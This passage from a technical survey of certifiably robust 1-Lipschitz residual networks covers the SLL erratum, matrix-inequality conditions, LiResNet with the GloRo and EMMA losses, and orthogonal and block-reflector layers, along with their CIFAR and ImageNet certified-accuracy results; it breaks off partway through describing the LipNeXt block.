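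The erratum of October 2023 gives two fixes. One, called surrogate training, trains with the faulty formula and then evaluates the resulting weights with the correct one. The other replaces each $q_i$ with $\exp(q_i)$, which is always positive, so it needs no $\varepsilon$. Hu suggested a third fix, which adds $\varepsilon$ to the numerator too. This is safe because the theorem holds for any positive weights, but it scored worse on CIFAR-100.

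The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL, largest, faulty code | 236M | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL, largest, exponential weights | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| SLL, largest, surrogate training | 236M | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 21.5 |
| SLL, second largest, exponential weights | 118M | 72.6 | 64.2 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 20.3 |
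| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| Convex potential, largest | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | not reported |

With the correction, the largest network lost 1 point at the smallest radius and 6.7 points at radius 1. The smallest network lost at most 1 point at any radius. Small errors can multiply across more layers in a deeper network, which may explain the difference.

After the correction, AOL leads on CIFAR-10 at radii of 72/255 and above, with a little over half the parameters of the largest SLL network. SLL still leads by less than a percentage point at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, SLL still leads AOL at every radius, with 36.7% against 33.7% at 36/255.

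The main results table of the corrected paper still lists 65.8% for CIFAR-10, while the table in the erratum lists 64.8%. The lower figure is the right one for comparisons, because the networks behind the higher one had no valid certificate. The erratum does not cover TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, so the 23.2% at 36/255 that the original code gave for the largest network needs the same caution.

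The comparison with convex potential layers also mixes the effects of the layer and the training recipe. Araujo and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200 and used a loss that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score to encourage larger margins. Doubling the offset for the smallest SLL network lowered its clean accuracy from 73.3% to 70.0% and raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 15.3% to 22.7%. Those runs used the original code, but larger margins would be expected to shift the results in this direction. Much of the 14-point lead over the convex potential network at 108/255 could come from the loss.

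The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy also persists. Against AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks, the smallest SLL network kept 68.1% accuracy at radius 36/255 and 35.0% at radius 1, while its certified accuracy was 62.6% and 20.4%. AutoAttack is stronger than the ten gradient steps Meunier and colleagues used, so weak attacks probably don't explain the whole gap.

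### Other skip paths and branches

The condition $W^\top W \preceq T$ is a special case of a more general inequality for the layer

$$h(x) = Hx + G\,\sigma(W^\top x + b)$$

in which the skip path has its own matrix $H$ and the branch has an output matrix $G$ unrelated to $W$. Araujo and colleagues prove that this layer is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with non-negative entries satisfies

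$$\begin{pmatrix} I - H^\top H & -H^\top G - W\Lambda \\ -G^\top H - \Lambda W^\top & 2\Lambda - G^\top G \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0$$

For an ordinary skip path, $H = I$ and the upper left block is zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero diagonal block must also have zeros in the rest of those rows, so $G = -W\Lambda$. The branch's output matrix must therefore be the transpose of its input matrix, negated and scaled by a positive factor for each unit. Substituting $T = 2\Lambda^{-1}$ turns the rest of the inequality back into $W^\top W \preceq T$.

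This explains why every residual layer so far has had the same shape. With an unscaled skip path and one hidden layer, the quadratic constraint can certify a Lipschitz constant of 1 only for branches of this shape. An independent output matrix $G$ requires either a skip path that shrinks distances, so that $I - H^\top H$ is nonzero, or a Lipschitz bound above 1. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) allows a bound above 1. It states a matrix inequality for a residual layer with two independent weight matrices and notes that longer or convolutional branches lead to similar inequalities. It uses them to bound the Lipschitz constants of given networks rather than to design 1-Lipschitz layers.

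### Sandwich layers

Without a skip path, $H = 0$ and the room is largest. Wang and Manchester used it in 2023 for the sandwich layer:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{2}\,A^\top\Psi\,\sigma\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I$$

The matrix $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries. A Cayley transform produces matrices $A$ and $B$ that satisfy the constraint. The activation sits between two different weight matrices, whereas a spectrally normalized layer bounds one matrix at a time.

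The same quadratic constraint, now with the weights $\Psi^2$, shows that the sandwich layer is 1-Lipschitz. It also reveals how the layer relates to the residual family. Let $r(x) = x - \sqrt{2}\,B^\top\Psi\,\sigma(\sqrt{2}\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b)$, which is the residual layer of Araujo and colleagues with $W = \sqrt{2}\,B^\top\Psi^{-1}$ and $T = 2\Psi^{-2}$. The constraint gives

$$\|\Delta g\|^2 + \|\Delta r\|^2 \le \|\Delta x\|^2$$

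For any two inputs, the squared distances between the two layers' outputs add up to at most the squared distance between the inputs. With single numbers $\Psi = 1$, $B = \sin\theta$ and $A = \cos\theta$, the sandwich layer has slope $\sin 2\theta$ and the residual layer has slope $\cos 2\theta$ where the unit is active. These slopes are 1 and 0 at 45 degrees, and 0 and $-1$ at 90 degrees.

### Branches with several layers

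The general inequality extends to branches with several layers if one adds a quadratic constraint for each activation. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, wrote out the resulting matrix for

$$x' = Ax + Bw_n, \qquad w_i = \sigma(C_iw_{i-1} + b_i), \quad w_0 = x$$

With a skip path $A = I$ and a target constant of 1, the input block of this matrix is again zero, so the rest of its rows must be zero too. With one hidden layer, the terms from $B$ and $C_1$ fall in the same block and can cancel, which gives the transposed branch. With two or more hidden layers, they fall in different blocks and must each be zero, so $C_1 = 0$ and the branch is constant.

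This is a limitation of the proof method, since 1-Lipschitz blocks of this kind do exist. For example, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ equals $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and is 1-Lipschitz, but the method cannot certify it in the nested form. The method can certify a block with a deeper branch only if its skip path shrinks every direction.

Juston, Norris and colleagues accepted such a skip path and applied Gershgorin's theorem to the full matrix. The resulting bound on $C_1$ was too strict to be useful. It is inversely proportional to a set of multipliers that grow from layer to layer, so $C_1$ shrank to almost nothing and the block became the linear map $Ax$. When they tried to fit $\frac{1}{2}\sin x$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, which should be easy for a 1-Lipschitz network because the function's Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, every optimizer, activation and network size they tried produced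 a straight line.

*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, replaces Gershgorin's estimate with an exact factorization of the matrix into $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular and $D$ is block diagonal. The matrix is positive semidefinite if every block of $D$ is, so one can choose $A$, then $C_1$, and so on up to $B$, keeping each block positive.

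However, the printed formula for the last block omits cross terms. In the factorization, one entry of $L$ is the sum of a matrix from the skip path and a matrix from the last inner layer, but the formula squares each matrix separately instead of squaring their sum. The omission matters even with one hidden layer and scalar weights. The values $A = 0.9$ and $C_1 = B = \sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.436$ meet all the published constraints for a Lipschitz constant of 1, but with ReLU the block's slope for positive inputs is $0.9 + 0.19 = 1.09$.

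With the same $A$ and $C_1$, the inequality with the cross terms allows $B$ to range from about −0.98 to 0.19, while the published constraint, which omits them, allows −0.44 to 0.44. The published constraint is too loose when the branch reinforces the skip path and too strict when the branch opposes it, because only the cross terms depend on the branch's direction.

Juston and colleagues compared their layers with AOL, SLL, orthogonal and sandwich layers on 121 small classification datasets from the UCI repository, most of them tabular. Sandwich layers had the best certified accuracy overall. The residual $LDL^\top$ network came second, with an average certified accuracy of 52.9% at radius 72/255 and a clean accuracy of 70.2%. A plain $LDL^\top$ network without skip paths had 72.2% clean accuracy but only 42.9% certified accuracy at that radius.

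The plain version has no skip path, so no term is missing. The certified scores of the residual version are sound only if the code includes the cross terms or checks the finished network another way. Until someone confirms this, the results do not establish that a deeper branch improves on SLL.

### Sorting activations

MinMax and the other GroupSort activations are not slope-restricted, so none of these conditions cover them inside a branch. Sorting a group of numbers never increases the distance between two inputs and leaves the group's sum unchanged. Pauli and colleagues used these two facts to derive a replacement for the quadratic constraint, in which each group contributes one non-negative multiplier for the distance and several free multipliers for the sum. They also state the resulting inequality for a residual network with several blocks.

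Dropping the extra sum terms does not loosen the bound for plain networks, but residual networks need at least one of them. These terms are the only part of the constraint that links the activation's input to its output through an inner product. Without them, the inequality would compare only lengths, and the bound on a residual block would lose the information about direction that makes it tighter than $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f)$.

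Pauli and colleagues solve their inequality numerically for trained networks. They do not derive a formula for $T$ that would give a 1-Lipschitz residual layer with MinMax in its branch, whereas Araujo and colleagues derived such a formula for slope-restricted activations.

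## Linear residual blocks and the first deterministic ImageNet certificates

The matrix inequality for 1-Lipschitz residual layers cannot certify a branch with several layers behind an ordinary skip path, and it gives no formula for a branch with MinMax inside. Hu and colleagues did without both in 2023. Their branch is a single convolution, and the activation comes after the sum:

$$z = \sigma\big(x + \mathrm{Conv}(x)\big)$$

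A convolution is a linear map, so $x + \mathrm{Conv}(x)$ is also linear, and its Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, which power iteration can estimate directly. The activation is applied after the sum and contributes a factor of 1 to the bound if it is 1-Lipschitz, so the block can use MinMax. Hu and colleagues call this a linear residual block and the network built from it LiResNet.

### One kernel for both paths

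Copying the input is itself a convolution. Its kernel $\delta$ has a 1 at the centre for each channel paired with itself and 0 everywhere else. If the branch has the learned kernel $W$, then

$$x + W * x = (\delta + W) * x$$

and the whole sum is one convolution with kernel $\delta + W$. A conventional branch has an activation between its convolutions, so no single kernel describes the sum, and the quick bound has to treat the skip path and the branch separately.

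On four numbers arranged in a ring, a branch with kernel (0.25, −0.5, 0.25) maps each number to a quarter of the sum of its two neighbours minus half of the number itself. Adding the identity kernel $\delta$ = (0, 1, 0) gives the combined kernel (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which is a simple blur.

| Input | Branch output | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) |
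| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

These inputs and a shifted copy of the second one form an orthogonal basis of eigenvectors, so they determine both norms. The branch has norm 1, which makes the quick bound 2. The combined kernel also has norm 1, because the branch can only subtract from the skip path. For twelve such blocks, the quick bound is 4,096, while the product of the combined norms is 1.

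Power iteration on the combined kernel needs only a forward step, $v = u + \mathrm{Conv}(u)$, and a transposed step, $v + \mathrm{Conv}^\top(v)$. Starting from (1, 0, 0, 0), the norm estimate is 0.612 before the first round, 0.957 after one and 0.997 after two.

This method gives the exact constant of each block but not of the whole network, so the ordinary slack of the product bound remains.

With the channel multipliers $\alpha$ and the factor $1/\sqrt{L}$ that Hu and colleagues use for a network of $L$ blocks, the block becomes

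$$z = \sigma\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\,\alpha \odot \mathrm{Conv}(x)\Big)$$

The extra factors only rescale the kernel, so the sum is still one convolution. The network starts with a stem, a single convolution that turns the image into feature maps. The stack of residual blocks follows, then a neck of one or two layers that converts the feature maps into a flat vector. The head, the last linear layer, turns this vector into one logit per class.

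### Putting the bound into the loss

Linear residual blocks do not have to be 1-Lipschitz, unlike convex potential layers, which are 1-Lipschitz for any weights. A block with $\|I + W\| = 1.3$ multiplies the network's Lipschitz bound by 1.3. Hu and colleagues keep the product of the layers' bounds small through the loss function, using a method called GloRo.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier one extra output, written $\bot$, which means "not certified". If $t$ is the predicted class and $K_{ti}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the gap between classes $t$ and $i$, the extra logit is

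$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq t}\big(f_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ti}\big)$$

This is the score that the most threatening rival class would have if an attacker used the whole radius $\varepsilon$ to close the gap. If $f_t(x)$ is still larger than $f_\bot(x)$, no rival can overtake class $t$ within that radius, so the prediction is certified. For example, suppose the logits are 5.0, 3.5 and 1.0, and $\varepsilon K_{ti} = 2$ for both rivals. The extra logit is 5.5, which is the largest, so the input is not certified. If training halves the Lipschitz bound without changing the logits, the extra logit drops to 4.5 and the input is certified.

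Leino and colleagues then train with the usual cross-entropy loss, after appending a zero to each label to mark $\bot$ as always wrong. The loss is low only when the network both classifies an image correctly and certifies it. Since $K_{ti}$ contains the norms of all layers, the gradient also reaches those norms, and training reduces a block's stretch wherever this gains more certified margin than it loses. They also offer a second loss, which adds cross-entropy on the original logits to a weighted penalty on the difference between the outputs with and without the extra logit. The weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

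Leino and colleagues used a global Lipschitz bound, although earlier work had suggested that certification needs local ones. They proved that, in principle, a global bound can certify any finite set of points that local bounds can. If a classifier certifies the points with local bounds, any two with different labels are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A function that grows in proportion to the distance from a boundary drawn midway between such points then certifies all of them with a single global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this function, or that the product bound will be tight for it.

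On CIFAR-10, the product bound for their convolutional network was about 12 million with standard training and 15.8 with GloRo. A search for large gradients in the GloRo network found a value of 11.0, so the bound was at most about 1.4 times the true Lipschitz constant. They estimated that using 11.0 in place of 15.8 would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%.

The next table compares GloRo with two earlier methods of training for certificates, KW and BCP, and with randomized smoothing, on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. KW analyses each image through a relaxed optimization problem, and BCP computes a local Lipschitz bound for each image. The times are for certifying the whole test set.

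| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 s |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 5.8 s |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 42 min |
| Randomized smoothing (probabilistic) | 74.1% | 64.2% | over 10 h |

GloRo is fast because one calculation of the global bound after training covers every later prediction.

That calculation must not underestimate the norms, but GloRo's reference code sometimes did. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example with a first layer whose only weight is $10^{-5}$. The code estimated its norm at $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$, about 6% too low, which would make certified radii about 6% too large. The error appears in models with small weights. The paper describes the code as good enough for training but recommends a verified certifier for networks in safety-critical use.

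### The shifting runner-up and the EMMA loss

The extra logit $f_\bot$ depends on one rival at a time. When two rivals are almost level, a training step pushes one of them down, the other becomes the runner-up, and the next step has to push that one instead. The more classes a dataset has, the more rivals can take turns. Hu and colleagues wanted a loss that holds all rivals back at once, which they named Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA). For an image with true class $y$, it is

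$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x) + \varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \min\!\left(\varepsilon,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{f_y(x) - f_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\right)\right)$$

The loss adds a worst-case term $\varepsilon_i K_{yi}$ to the logit of each class $i$ other than the true class $y$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the certified radius against class $i$ alone, capped at the target radius $\varepsilon$.

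The cap and the floor produce three cases. If a rival class's logit is already higher than the true class's, it gets no bonus, and the loss treats it like ordinary cross-entropy. If the rival's logit is lower, but by too little for a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$, the bonus raises it to equal the true class's logit. If it is lower by more than that, it gets the full bonus $\varepsilon K_{yi}$ and remains lower. The loss therefore doesn't demand a full margin on images that the network does not yet classify correctly.

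The optimizer must treat $\varepsilon_i$ as a constant. Otherwise, in the second case, the rival's adjusted score would equal $f_y(x)$ identically, and its term would give no gradient to widen the gap.

Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, three rival classes have logits of 0.70, 0.69 and −1.0, and $\varepsilon K$ is 0.2 for each rival. The table shows how strongly one gradient step pushes down each rival's logit.

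| Rival's logit | GloRo with the extra logit | EMMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| −1.0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

GloRo pushes the first rival more than twice as hard as the second, although their logits differ by only 0.01. EMMA pushes them almost equally.

EMMA partly returns to the older loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues, which added $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon K$ to every logit except that of the true class. Leino and colleagues criticized that loss for penalizing classes whose boundaries are far from the input, and used a single extra logit to avoid this. EMMA still adds a bonus to distant classes, but the exponential gives them little weight, as the last row shows. The per-pair constants $K_{yi}$ and the cap on $\varepsilon_i$ also make the bonuses smaller than in the older loss.

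### Plain, conventional and linear residual networks

To isolate the effect of linear residual blocks, Hu and colleagues compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at three depths: plain networks without skip paths, conventional residual networks with nonlinear branches and the bound 1 + Lip(f), and networks with linear residual blocks. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at radius 36/255.

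| Blocks | Plain | Conventional residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

At 6 blocks the conventional residual network is 3.7 points behind the plain one, which matches the older finding that skip paths reduced certified accuracy. The order reverses at greater depth, where the plain networks get worse and then fail to train. The conventional residual networks train at every depth but do not improve with it. The linear residual networks do improve, but only by 1.1 points when the number of blocks triples.

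These results suggest that the skip path keeps deep networks trainable, since both kinds of residual network converged at 18 blocks, and that the tight bound raises certified accuracy, by 5 to 6.5 points over the conventional blocks. Size does not explain this lead, because the conventional networks have more layers for the same number of blocks. Each of their branches stacks several convolutions, while a linear branch has one.

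The comparison does not show how much of that lead comes from the loose bound 1 + Lip(f). Certifying the same trained conventional networks with a tighter method, such as LipSDP, would show this, but it would take a great deal of computation at this size.

### Is it still a residual network?

Any convolution kernel $K$ with equal numbers of input and output channels can be written as $\delta + W$ with $W = K - \delta$. The linear residual block is therefore a reparameterized ordinary convolution, and a LiResNet can compute exactly the same functions as a plain convolutional network of the same depth and width. Its skip connections bypass only linear layers, so the signal goes through every activation, whereas the skip path in a conventional residual network bypasses at least one. One could fairly object that Hu and colleagues found a better way to train plain networks, not a way to certify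 residual ones.

They argue that the skip path helps training. The depth comparison supports this, since the plain networks could represent everything the linear residual networks did but still scored 7.1 points lower at 12 blocks. In a follow-up, *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to fully connected layers and again argue that the residual form makes training more effective when many layers are stacked.

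The reason must lie in the details of the optimization, because the gradient with respect to $W$ in $\delta + W$ equals the gradient with respect to $K$. If both versions start from the same function and use no other terms, gradient descent follows the same path for both. They differ in three respects.

1. Small random weights in $W$ put the block close to the identity, while small random weights in $K$ put it close to zero.
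2. Weight decay pulls the linear residual block towards the identity and the plain convolution towards zero.
3. The factor $1/\sqrt{L}$ shrinks both the gradient that reaches $W$ and the effect of each change in $W$. With 12 blocks, one step of plain gradient descent therefore changes the combined kernel by a twelfth as much.

Initialization matters a lot for a network with a Lipschitz bound in its loss. A large square matrix with independent Gaussian entries, scaled to norm 1, shrinks a typical vector to about half its length. Eighteen such layers shrink typical distances by a factor of about 262,000 while the product bound stays at 1, so the margins are tiny compared with what the bound allows. If each layer is instead the identity plus a random matrix of norm 0.1, typical distances hardly change, and the product bound for 18 layers is only about 3.4. Adding MinMax activations does not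 change this, because they preserve the length of the gradient.

A plain convolution can also be initialized to the identity plus small noise, so the best test of the objection would be to train a plain network from that initialization. If it matched the LiResNet, the skip path would be only a convenient way to get a good initialization. The certificates would be valid either way, since they depend only on the final weights.

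### ImageNet

Before 2023, deterministic Lipschitz certificates had not scaled beyond TinyImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a LiResNet on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. It classified 45.6% of the validation images correctly and certified 35.0% at radius 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 images took under a minute. In the published abstract, Hu and colleagues describe these as the first fast deterministic guarantees on ImageNet.

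The clean accuracy was low compared with that of a standard ResNet-50, which gets about three quarters of these images right. But the network certified 77% of the images it classified correctly. The radius is small for images of this size. A perturbation of 36/255 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by less than a tenth of one of the 255 intensity steps, compared with about two thirds of a step on CIFAR-10.

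The next table compares LiResNet's scores at 36/255 with the best earlier scores among those Hu, Leino and colleagues compiled for the follow-up. The SLL scores come from the 2023 erratum.

| Dataset | Best earlier certified accuracy | LiResNet, certified | LiResNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% (SLL) | 70.0% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.7% (SLL) | 41.5% | 55.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 24.7% (sandwich layers) | 33.6% | 46.7% |
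| ImageNet | none | 35.0% | 45.6% |

The first three LiResNet scores are partly due to extra training data. For those datasets, Hu and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model, which the earlier networks did not use. The follow-up measured the effect of such images on a larger version of the network, with a better generator. That network certified 69.2% of CIFAR-10 when trained only on real images and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 39.0% and 50.1%. The architecture's own lead over SLL is therefore probably much smaller than the table suggests. Hu and colleagues used no generated images for ImageNet, so that score avoids this confound, but there was no earlier result to compare it with.

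Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Networks with a tight Lipschitz bound tend to underfit, and much of their limited capacity goes to hard or unusual photographs.

The follow-up also compared GloRo's soft control with a hard constraint. In large fully connected layers at the end of the network, exactly orthogonal weights certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 and 50.1% of CIFAR-100, against 77.0% and 48.2% for ordinary weights with the GloRo loss. Hu, Leino and colleagues kept GloRo for the convolutions because making a convolution orthogonal requires Fourier transforms of the feature maps, which take a lot of computation in large models.

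These scores are from 2023. The follow-up raised the ImageNet figure to 38.3% by the end of that year, and *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, has since used a 1-Lipschitz network without convolutions.

### Transformers

A Transformer block has one residual branch that applies a small network to each position separately and another that uses attention to mix information between positions. Hu and colleagues also tried linear residual blocks in Transformers and found that attention was a larger obstacle than the skip connections.

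The linear block helps with the first kind of branch, because each linear layer in the small network can have its own skip path and its own exact norm. It does not help with attention, because the weights that attention uses to mix positions depend on the input. This means $x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)$ is not a linear map, and there is no fixed matrix to apply power iteration to. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant.

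The follow-up tested a spatial MLP, which replaces the input-dependent weights with a fixed learned matrix $W$ that mixes positions within each channel. With a skip path, it is a linear residual block with Lipschitz constant $\|I + W\|$ that mixes positions across the whole image instead of a small neighbourhood. Hu, Leino and colleagues added such blocks to a 12-block LiResNet with 512 channels and measured certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

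| Change to the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| 8 spatial MLP blocks after the last convolution | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| 1 spatial MLP block after every convolution | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| 8 fully connected layers before the head | 73.4% | 43.6% |

The spatial MLP blocks changed the scores by at most 0.3 points. Giving different groups of channels their own mixing matrices, with 2 to 32 groups, also made little difference. The network still had room to improve, since adding eight ordinary fully connected layers raised the scores by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100. Spatial MLPs perform comparably to Transformers and convolutional networks in standard training, so Hu, Leino and colleagues suspect that spatial MLPs lack the capacity for certified training, where the Lipschitz bound already limits each layer.

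## Later ImageNet-scale designs, with and without a skip connection

Three later designs have beaten LiResNet's 35.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255. The first two keep an identity term in their weight formulas. The third, which scores highest, has no additive skip path.

### Cholesky-orthogonalized residual layers

The follow-up by Hu, Leino and colleagues keeps LiResNet's twelve linear residual convolutions and adds eight fully connected layers of 2,048 units before the head. A linear residual layer multiplies its input by $I + V$, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Hu, Leino and colleagues turn $A = I + V$ into an orthogonal matrix $W$ and use $Wx$ as the layer. They do this with the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a symmetric positive definite matrix as $LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular:

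$$AA^\top = LL^\top, \qquad W = L^{-1}A, \qquad WW^\top = L^{-1}(LL^\top)L^{-\top} = I$$

This gives the same matrix as the Gram–Schmidt process, which takes the rows in order, removes from each row its components along the earlier ones, and scales what is left to length 1. For example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad L = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

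When $V$ is small, $W$ is approximately $I + U - U^\top$, where $U$ is the part of $V$ above the diagonal. The layer is then the identity plus a small skew-symmetric matrix, which is roughly a slight rotation. Training starts near the identity map that a skip connection would provide.

Orthogonal weights help most in large dense layers, where the GloRo loss is slow to control the norm. Power iteration needs more rounds to give a reliable gradient when the vectors are longer. Dense layers controlled by GloRo lagged behind SLL and sandwich layers early in training and overtook them only after 300 to 600 epochs. Among the exactly orthogonal options, the matrix exponential matched the Cholesky layers in accuracy, but an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 51.2 seconds with the matrix exponential and 32.4 seconds with the Cholesky layers.

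The table shows certified accuracy in percent at radius 36/255 as they added each change.

| Change, added in turn | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers before the head | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| Orthogonal weights in the neck | 74.5 | 44.9 |
| Cholesky residual layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| Better generated images, and more of them | 78.1 | 50.1 |

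For the last row, they switched to a stronger diffusion model and used an ordinary classifier to discard the fifth of the images that least matched their labels. They also raised the share of generated images in each batch from half to three quarters. Training on generated images alone gave 75.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 6 points more than training on real images alone.

A gap remains between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the final network kept 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, 4 points above its certified accuracy, and 69.6% at 108/255, 16 points above. The better of two randomized smoothing methods still had higher certified accuracy than the network. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 69.5% for the network, 61.0% for the original smoothing method and 79.3% for a version that first removes the noise with a diffusion model. At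 radius 1, the figures were 35.1%, 22.0% and 35.5%.

On ImageNet, Hu, Leino and colleagues added the new layers and two million generated images together, which raised certified accuracy to 38.3%. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) later retrained this network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. They got 35.3% without generated images and 38.4% with two million images from a newer generator. Nearly all of the gain on ImageNet therefore seems to come from the data, although the retraining may have differed from the original in other ways.

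### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues built their own network, BRONet, from block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers. The weight matrix of such a layer is

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

where $V$ is any matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ linearly independent columns. The matrix $P = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ projects a vector onto the space that the columns of $V$ span. The layer is therefore a skip path $x$ plus a linear branch $-2Px$.

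To see that it preserves length, split $x$ into $Px$ and the remainder $x - Px$, which is perpendicular to it. The layer outputs $(x - Px) - Px$, so it flips the sign of one part and leaves the other alone. The same result follows from the condition for a residual block to be 1-Lipschitz, $2\langle d, g\rangle + \|g\|^2 \le 0$, where $d$ is the input difference and $g$ is the branch difference. Here $g = -2Pd$ and $\langle d, Pd\rangle = \|Pd\|^2$, so

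$$2\langle d, g\rangle + \|g\|^2 = -4\|Pd\|^2 + 4\|Pd\|^2 = 0$$

The condition holds with equality for every pair of inputs. The quick bound for the same layer is 3, because the branch has Lipschitz constant 2.

With the single column $V = (3, 4)^\top$, the BRO layer maps $(1, 1)$ to $(-0.68, -1.24)$, the same reflection as in the first worked example of a convex potential layer. The BRO layer reflects every input, whereas the convex potential layer reflects only those on one side of a line, because its ReLU sits inside the branch. The BRO network gets its nonlinearity from a MinMax activation after the layer.

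A reflector has $n$ eigenvalues equal to −1 and $m - n$ equal to 1. If $V$ is square, the layer is $-x$, so $V$ needs fewer columns than rows. On ImageNet, BRONet uses half as many columns as rows. A single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because reflectors are symmetric and some orthogonal matrices, such as a quarter turn, are not. Two reflections across lines 45 degrees apart produce a quarter turn, so stacking layers removes much of this restriction.

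For images, Lai and colleagues build a convolution from the formula using the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution with wrap-around edges into a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each frequency. They apply the formula to each of these matrices. The resulting matrices and the Fourier transform both preserve length, so the whole convolution does too. The calculation needs no iterative approximation, whereas skew orthogonal convolutions truncate an infinite series.

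BRONet also borrows LiResNet's parameterization, replacing $V$ with $I + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{L}}V$ before applying the reflector formula, so each layer contains two identity terms. Lai and colleagues found that this parameterization helped. If the added identity covers the first $n$ channels, a small $V$ gives a layer that flips the sign of those channels and copies the rest.

The ImageNet network has six ordinary convolutions followed by eight BRO convolutions. Lai and colleagues used ordinary convolutions first because they found that flexible early layers trained better. The loss function controls the norms of those six layers, but the network's certificate still depends on accurate estimates of them.

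Lai and colleagues also changed the loss function to a logit annealing loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by $(1 - p)^5$, where $p$ is the softmax probability of the true class after subtracting an offset from its logit. An image with $p = 0.3$ keeps 17% of its cross-entropy, and one with $p = 0.9$ keeps 0.001%. They reasoned that a Lipschitz-bounded network cannot have large margins on every image, so training should stop enlarging margins that are already large enough.

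The next table gives accuracies in percent on ImageNet without generated images, again adding one change at a time.

| Change, added in turn | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained LiResNet with Cholesky layers | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Logit annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| l2 pooling in the neck | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| BRO convolutions | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |

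At 36/255, the loss accounts for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained and the reflectors for 0.5. With two million generated images, BRONet reached 40.7%.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, has neither an additive skip path nor an ordinary convolution. Its block maps a feature map $X$ to

$$Z = \sigma\big(MR^\top S(R(X + p)) + b\big)$$

1. Add a learned map $p$ that marks each position in the image. It is the same for every image, so it cancels when two inputs are compared.
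2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Apply the shift $S$, which moves a sixteenth of the channels one pixel in each of the four directions, with wrap-around at the edges. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. Multiply by $R^\top$, which undoes the first mixing, then by a second orthogonal matrix $M$, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

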